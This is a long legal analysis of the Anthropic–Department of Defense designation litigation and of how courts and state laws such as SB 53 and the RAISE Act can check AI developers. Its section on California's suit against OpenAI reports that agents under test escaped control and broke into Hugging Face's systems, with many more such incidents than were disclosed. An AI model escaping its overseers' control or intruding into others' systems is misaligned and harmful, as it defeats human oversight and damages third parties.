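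How fast a ruling goes out of date depends on its reasons. Judge Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, which will also be true of the next model. Judge Lin relied mostly on what officials wrote and did in February and March, which new models can't change. A ruling based on how often one version of Claude refused military requests would have been out of date before the appeal was over.

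A lawsuit over an order that names particular models, as the June export order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could become moot if the company replaces those models before the court rules. Federal courts dismiss a case as moot when a ruling would no longer make any difference, because the parties must have a live dispute throughout the case.

The main exception is for disputes that are likely to happen again but end too quickly for a court to review. In *Southern Pacific Terminal v. ICC* (1911), a regulator's order about a Texas port expired after two years, while the case was still on appeal. The Supreme Court decided the case anyway, because otherwise the regulator could keep issuing short orders that no court would review. Today the plaintiff must show that the conduct was too brief to litigate fully and that the plaintiff has a reasonable chance of facing it again.

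The Court applied this exception to government purchasing in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). A company owned by a veteran complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had not reserved certain contracts for firms like it. By the time the case reached the justices, other companies had finished the work. The Court noted that the contracts had taken less than two years, too short for full review, and that the company would probably bid again. By that measure, most disputes over access to an AI model would also be too short for full review.

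The exception would have helped most in June, when the export order lasted 19 days. Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Commerce might do the same to its next model. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued but soon dropped its case, would have had to show that Commerce was likely to cut off its own access again, which is harder. Even with the exception, Legion could not have recovered the 19 days, only won a ruling that might discourage the next order.

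Anthropic did not need the exception for its designations, because they had no end date. Even after the last office deleted Claude, the Section 4713 designation would stop the company from competing for new work. If the Department withdrew the designation to avoid a ruling, the company could rely on the rule from the No Fly List case, *FBI v. Fikre*, that a defendant cannot end a case just by stopping the conduct.

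The government had already tried a version of that argument in California, where it told Judge Lin that she need not issue a permanent injunction because it had stopped the conduct. She applied the test from *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about a South Carolina waste incinerator that began obeying its pollution permit after environmental groups sued. Under that test, it must be "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not resume. The government had stopped only because of her March injunction, and it was still defending the designation and refusing to agree to an order against it.

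### What happened to the February 27 ban

Long before it lost, the government conceded in court that no statute supported the broadest part of Hegseth's post, his ban on commercial activity. Its lawyers then asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

Lin refused in her August ruling. Hegseth had called the decision final and effective immediately, and nobody had withdrawn it. On its face, the post meant that any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the military between February 27 and her injunction had violated the ban. Lin also noted that the Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly declining to renew those companies' contracts. She reasoned that if courts ignored orders because officials had no power to issue them, officials could escape review by exceeding their authority.

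The concession was still useful to contractors, who could cite it if an official later objected to their use of Claude on civilian work. But a lawyer's statement in a brief binds the government much less firmly than a court order does, and Hegseth never corrected the post himself. Courts therefore have a good reason to rule on a measure even after its defenders have abandoned it.

### The August remedy

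Judge Lin decided that Anthropic should get three kinds of relief, and left the exact terms to a separate order. She would declare the government's actions unlawful, cancel the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's contractor ban, and permanently bar the agencies from carrying out the February 27 orders. The government objected to all three.

The government argued that a court cannot issue a declaration against the President. Judge Lin answered that Anthropic had not sued him, and that the relief would apply to the agencies carrying out his order. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's ruling had likewise applied to the Commerce Secretary, not to President Truman.

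The government also asked Lin to send the designation back to the Department without canceling it, as the D.C. Circuit had just done in Hesai's case. Ninth Circuit judges weigh how serious an agency's errors are against the disruption that canceling its decision would cause. They once left a faulty environmental decision in place because canceling it could have led to blackouts. Lin saw no comparable danger, since the designation had been frozen for more than five months and the government had not identified any resulting harm. The errors in *Hesai* were also only procedural, whereas she had found that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct at all.

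Finally, the government argued that she could cancel the designation or issue an injunction, but not both. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically modified alfalfa, the Supreme Court suggested that a judge should not add an injunction when canceling the agency's decision is enough. Lin did not decide whether that applies to constitutional claims, because canceling the designation alone would not have affected the President's order or prevented agencies from retaliating again. An injunction also has the advantage that a court can punish officials who disobey it.

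Some agencies in the lawsuit had done nothing to carry out the President's order, and Lin ruled in their favor on every claim. Anthropic had argued that the agencies broke a law against imposing sanctions without legal authority. The government called their actions "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin found that nine agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Defense, had issued final orders. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, along with NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, won on that claim because the steps they took might have been temporary, but they lost on free speech and due process.

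Lin also left every agency free to end its business with Anthropic lawfully. An agency would violate the injunction if it announced that it was obeying the President's post, but probably not if it dropped Claude next year and said another model was cheaper, unless Anthropic could prove that the price was an excuse.

Few people would have noticed a change when the final ruling came on August 27, because the March injunction had already restored most of what the ruling protected. Its main effect was to keep that protection from lapsing, at least until an appeal.

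### The Department and the other agencies

A week later, on September 3, a senior Department official said that the blacklisting still stood. Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company. The official's statement was consistent with Judge Lin's ruling, which did not cover the Section 4713 designation.

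The administration was divided in practice too. According to news reports that Lin cited, the Office of Management and Budget, which helps the White House supervise agencies, began working out in April how those agencies could use Mythos. NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Claude after the President's post, began deploying it. So did the NSA, even though it is part of the Department.

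The March injunction allowed civilian agencies to use Mythos, so their use of it is one of the clearest effects of a court ruling in the dispute. But the injunction did not require any of them to use it. They seem to have wanted a model that could find software flaws, and the injunction let them get one without disobeying the President.

The NSA's case is harder to explain. It could have received one of the Department's exemptions, though no one has confirmed that. Anthropic also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, and a procurement law applies less directly to products the government doesn't buy. But Davies's removal order covered Anthropic's products on all Department systems, whether or not the Department had paid for them.

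### Contractors

After the two courts' rulings, contractors may not use Claude in covered work for the Department, but they may use it for anything else. This rule is difficult to follow because software companies build on each other's products, and a contractor may not know which of its tools send requests to Claude. Breaking Defense pointed out that even making an accurate inventory can be complicated.

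A contractor must also certify that it has complied, and a company that knowingly makes a false claim to the government can owe triple damages. Dropping Claude everywhere may cost less than proving where it isn't used. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping it everywhere, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Department may therefore get part of what Hegseth's post demanded.

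Some customers had gone further than the designations required before any court ruled. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which neither designation covered. Trade groups told Judge Lin that members were redesigning their products to keep their Department contracts.

The September ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicted. Anthropic had warned when the case began that the principles at stake affected every contractor whose views the government dislikes, Metz reported in April in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Katsas found that speech had not caused the designation, but a cautious contractor will notice that Emil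 Michael's memorandum counted hostility in the press as part of the risk.

This is a prediction, and it will be hard to test. Nobody can count the complaints that companies decide not to make in public.

### Revenue

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Department. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 as a whole. But the full set of measures was in force for only about a month.

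In the first week of March, Anthropic was losing partnerships with defense contractors while more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Many of the new users sided with Anthropic in the dispute, so the ban brought in some of the business that made up for its losses.

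The company's growth during the spring is therefore weak evidence of whether the rulings mattered. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the Section 4713 designation, or much more slowly without the March injunction. The injunction probably protected more revenue than a stay would have, because it covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business. New consumer subscriptions also do not replace experience on classified projects, which a company may need to win more of them.

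### The rehearing petition

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case before either the same three judges or the full court. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request.

According to Bot Mutiny, the petition makes four arguments. The one about the statute would change the most if it succeeded. Anthropic says that the majority's reading lets the Secretary exclude any contractor without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. If the full court agreed and adopted Judge Henderson's reading, the Department could no longer use Section 4713 against suppliers for openly enforcing their terms. That would also protect other AI developers.

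Anthropic also argues in its petition that Hegseth asserted urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" to skip the notice Congress required. If Anthropic won only on that ground, the Department could give proper notice, wait for a reply and reissue the designation.

Anthropic's constitutional argument about notice is more likely to succeed in court than to get the company back into the Department. In its petition, Anthropic complains that an American company with a long record of government service received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison is fair, because the D.C. Circuit had required the government to show a specific need before denying such groups a hearing in advance, and it did so again in *Hesai*. But in those cases the court left the groups and Hesai on their lists while the government corrected its procedure, and it might treat Anthropic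 the same way.

The petition disputes the majority's finding that Hegseth did not act because of Anthropic's speech, quoting his words about its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism." A win on this free speech claim would cancel the designation and make it risky for the Department to try again. But the Department could still buy from companies that accept all lawful uses, so Anthropic would probably not recover many of its lost sales.

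A full-court rehearing requires votes from a majority of the eligible judges. In June, eleven D.C. Circuit judges considered a similar request from the administration's opponents in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026), and a majority voted to rehear the case. If the same eleven take part, Anthropic needs six votes. Presumably Henderson would vote for rehearing, and Katsas and Rao would not.

The full court also reversed Rao and Henderson in August 2020, after they ordered a trial judge to end the prosecution of Michael Flynn, President Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department had asked. Henderson's vote for the administration in that case makes her dissent in Anthropic's case more notable, since she does not routinely rule against the executive.

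The three reversals since 2018 that Morse cites are encouraging for Anthropic, but Morse does not say how many times in those years the full court declined to rehear a panel ruling in the executive's favor, and appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing. The apparent conflict with *Hesai* is a better reason to expect a rehearing, because full courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent. Judge Lin's disagreement with the majority counts for less, since she is a trial judge in another part of the country.

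The full court's decision matters more than usual because Congress sends every challenge to a Section 4713 exclusion to the D.C. Circuit. With most federal laws, another appeals court can disagree, and the Supreme Court often settles the conflict. No other appeals court hears these cases, so only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress can correct the majority if it misread the law. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized Anthropic's warning that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment whenever they refuse the Department's demands.

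Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment but would not lift the ban, because the designation is the Department's decision and would remain in force unless the court suspended it. New briefs and another argument would probably delay a ruling until 2027, at least a year after the designation took effect.

### The Ninth Circuit

The government's appeal of Judge Lin's March injunction, on hold since April, now leaves the appeals court little to decide, because the permanent ruling in August replaced the temporary injunction. To challenge the August ruling, the government would need to file a new appeal within 60 days of the final judgment. It is unclear whether the government filed one.

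The government has reasons to appeal. The August ruling declares that the President's and the Secretary's orders were retaliation for speech, and other companies can cite that finding even though it does not bind other judges. The government can also quote a favorable D.C. Circuit opinion on free speech and due process. But the August ruling does not prevent the Department from keeping Claude out of its systems, and on appeal the government's lawyers would have to defend the February 27 posts before three new judges.

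## Whether courts can check the developers

The Anthropic cases were about what the government may do to a developer, and judges have had fewer chances to rule on developers' own conduct toward others. The most important test so far is a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026.

In one respect, courts should find it easier to check a developer than the Department. Judges do not owe a private company the deference they give the military on questions of danger, and only the government can claim the state secrets privilege. But a court can act only if someone has a legal claim, and legislatures have created few claims designed for frontier AI.

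### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials soon began demanding answers. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and 15 states jointly asked the company for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Seven weeks later he sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court.

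Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI, because the California Attorney General's Office supervises charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said negotiations over OpenAI's new corporate structure had won concessions ensuring it would put safety first. His lawsuit relies instead on two general laws, which his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page.

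One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure, closely monitored tests while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. When the state brings such a claim, it has to prove only that the promises were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone believed them or lost money because of them.

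The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. Cities have traditionally used it against pollution and blocked roads. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld its use against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Other courts have resisted this expansion. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products.

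OpenAI could cite the Oklahoma ruling, but Bonta's claim concerns what the company did in its own laboratory, not what customers did with a product. The claim is more like a suit against a factory whose chemicals leak into a river. He may have more trouble proving that the danger is continuing, since a judge orders a company to end a nuisance only if one still exists. His best evidence is OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

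Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up profits it made from the violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the foundation and the company. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI, but judges can count misleading statements separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

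An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. A judge could require the company to keep dangerous models on isolated systems, monitor them continuously and report every escape, with an independent expert checking compliance. The judge would be better placed to settle the technical questions than the judges in Anthropic's cases, because the evidence at trial would not be limited to an agency's record and both sides could question each other's experts.

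The suit could also force OpenAI to disclose more. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that he has sued, he can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its engineers testify. The company can ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public record.

OpenAI has so far responded only in public. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Being singled out is a weak legal defense, since a prosecutor may generally choose whom to sue first. The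 stronger safeguards could help OpenAI more, because it could argue that they make a court order unnecessary.

OpenAI has 30 days after receiving the complaint in California's lawsuit to respond in court, and no judge appears to have ruled on any part of the case. A week after filing, Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the case moves at the pace of Anthropic's cases, OpenAI will have released several new models before a final ruling.

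### The state frontier-AI laws

California also regulates companies like OpenAI through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a developer that breaks these rules or departs from its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, in a suit "brought only by the Attorney General".

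*California SB 53* (2025) was not an obvious basis for the suit against OpenAI. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. During drafting, lawmakers narrowed parts of the definition of an incident to cases that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

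Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, so he might still have argued that it broke its own framework. But SB 53 provides for penalties, while the older laws also let a judge order changes, which is probably the main reason to prefer them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also enforce some provisions, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Sharing these reports could spare New York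 some of the argument over subpoenas that California has had with OpenAI. The act gives private persons no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might show that a company is ignoring its own safety rules before anything goes wrong, while an incident report comes only afterward.

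All of this depends on elected or appointed officials choosing to act. An attorney general has limited staff and may not want to drive away a large employer. The federal government may also interfere, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

SB 53 does let one group of private people, employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a serious danger. They can also ask a judge for an early order protecting them. Developers must notify these employees of their rights every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). These suits protect the employee and do not make the company fix the danger, but they may give the attorney general evidence he would not otherwise see.

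### Private suits

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked the same court to restrain five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want the companies to halt further development. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

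State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, but in 2004 California voters added a requirement that private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's highest court relaxed this for organizations in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering one of Aetna's policies. The four groups could argue that they too have spent resources responding to the defendants' conduct.

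The Unfair Competition Law also offers a way around SB 53's ban on private suits. It lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, even if that law gives private parties no right to sue. The groups could therefore ask a judge to order a developer to obey SB 53, though they could not collect its penalties.

A judge who found violations would probably order the companies to correct them rather than stop building models. A halt would affect hundreds of millions of users and a large part of the stock market, and California's legislature chose transparency over a ban when it passed SB 53. California judges can also decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to make complex economic policy.

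A private person who sues over a public nuisance must show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. This is difficult for claims about AI in general, as Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows. A Hawaii resident and safety advocate asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures, alleging harm to Hawaii's whole economy and culture. Harm that widespread weakens a single resident's claim, though it is a reason for the state to sue.

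People whom a product has hurt directly are in a much stronger position. In California, judges have combined injury suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The National Law Review reported that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in these cases as a "software-based service" because the strictest rules on defective design apply to products and not to services. States are suing over similar harms. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office says Florida was the first, and Boone counted at least eight states by November. These cases concern chatbots that allegedly harmed their users, and none depends on a new AI law.

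### When the developer works for the military

SB 53 does not treat lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, and ordinary injury law becomes much weaker once a model is part of a military operation.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) is the main precedent on the liability of defense contractors. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia because the escape hatch opened outward and he could not push it against the water. His father sued the manufacturer and won $725,000 from a jury. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that such lawsuits would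 raise the prices the government pays and let judges and juries second-guess military design choices. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had repeatedly declined to give contractors this protection.

An AI developer would have trouble meeting the requirement on specifications. Scalia said the defense would not apply if an officer ordered stock helicopters by model number and they happened to have a bad hatch, because the government would not have chosen that feature. A general-purpose model is much like a stock helicopter. The Department did not specify how Claude should weigh evidence, and its lawyer told Judge Lin in July that it cannot inspect a model the way it inspects a rifle. Anthropic could more easily meet the requirement to warn, because Amodei told the Department in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Disclosing what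 a model cannot do therefore gives its developer more protection in court, although the Department treated the limits that followed from that warning as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

A developer sued over the use of its system in combat may not need *Boyle*, because courts have extended the government's protection from combat lawsuits to its contractors. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the dead sued the government and the makers of the ship's computerized air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit, holding that in wartime neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people whom the military targets, even by mistake. The relatives eventually received money through a diplomatic settlement of a case that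 Iran had brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice.

*Koohi* is the closest precedent for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the war that began on February 28, 2026. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Nobody has established what part AI played. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. It also said that the Department had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had any role, according to The Next Web.

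No one appears to have sued over the strike. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where *Koohi* binds the federal trial courts, so a suit against it there would probably fail early.

The relatives would also face the political question rule, which the D.C. Circuit used to dismiss earlier suits over American missile and drone strikes. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a dispute over unequal voting districts, the Supreme Court told judges to ask, among other things, whether the Constitution gives the issue to another branch and whether there is a workable legal standard for deciding it. The Court let that case proceed, since political interest in an issue does not by itself make it a "political question".

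The outcome of a suit against a military contractor usually depends on how much of the military's own judgment the court would have to examine. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), a contractor's truck overturned in an Iraq convoy and left a soldier with permanent brain damage. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed his wife's suit because the military had chosen the route, the speed and the distance between vehicles. But in *Harris v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2013), the Third Circuit allowed the parents of a soldier electrocuted in a barracks shower to sue over the contractor's maintenance, which a court could judge without reviewing a military decision.

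By that reasoning, an AI developer would be at greater risk of liability if its model gave wrong answers in a supply office than if the model helped choose targets. In a case like Minab, the developer's defense would raise military decisions, because it would argue that officers had supplied old data or failed to check the result. The *Koohi* judges did not think the political question rule barred a claim for damages, but they dismissed the case anyway. Together, these rules leave it to the Department and Congress to hold developers responsible where a mistake can do the most damage.

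### Who can challenge a developer's own limits

A different problem arises when a developer refuses to allow a military use of its AI. The Department objected that no supplier should have a veto, and it was able to test Anthropic's limits on use by excluding the company and defending that decision in court. Other parties' ability to have a court review such limits depends partly on whether the limits are ordinary terms of sale or a form of private power over public decisions.

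If a developer's limits on use are ordinary contract terms, courts mostly cannot check them. A company may decide what to sell, and people outside a contract usually have no rights under it. The Constitution doesn't help those people either, because it restrains governments and private bodies acting for governments. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind even a nonprofit running Manhattan's public-access television channels. A voter who thinks Anthropic's limits make the country less safe can ask Congress to act or ask the Department to use a competitor.

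The other answer is that a few companies now supply something governments may soon be unable to do without, so their terms work like public policy. Courts have occasionally treated private owners like governments. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a company that owned a whole town could not keep a Jehovah's Witness from handing out religious literature on its streets. The argument is stronger for limits that a developer trains into a model than for limits in a contract, because the customer cannot negotiate over training and may not discover a refusal until it needs the answer.

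The contract view fits the current facts better, since the Department had replacements for Claude within months. If one developer became far better than the rest, the argument about private power would be harder to dismiss, but it would still support legislation more than judicial review. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of a few firms that dominated Chicago's grain storage, because their business affected the public. The legislature set the cap, and the judges only had to decide whether it had the power to do so. A judge asked to strike down a private contract's ban on autonomous weapons would have no such rule from a legislature to apply.

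Antitrust law already covers limits that developers adopt together. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. An agreement among the leading laboratories not to sell AI for autonomous weapons might look like a similar boycott. The laboratories could reply that they were acting on principle and not for money, and cite the Court's 1982 decision protecting a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. A company that sets its limits alone runs much less legal risk.

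The contract view also leaves a developer free to drop its limits. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected Americans who had not signed the contract and could not have enforced the ban. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that public clinics could not sue drugmakers for charging them more than the companies' price agreements with the federal government allowed, although the agreements existed for the clinics' benefit.

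Shareholders have slightly more power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets investors sue to enforce that duty if they own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. Anthropic went public in November, so a fund with a modest stake could now argue that the directors had given up a safety limit for money, or kept one at too high a cost. The fund would probably lose, because judges uphold a decision that informed directors with no personal interest in it could reasonably have made.

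A state attorney general has a better claim if a developer advertises a limit and secretly abandons it. The attorney general could sue the developer for deceiving the public, much as Bonta is suing OpenAI over its promises about testing. The developer could avoid that claim by announcing the change.
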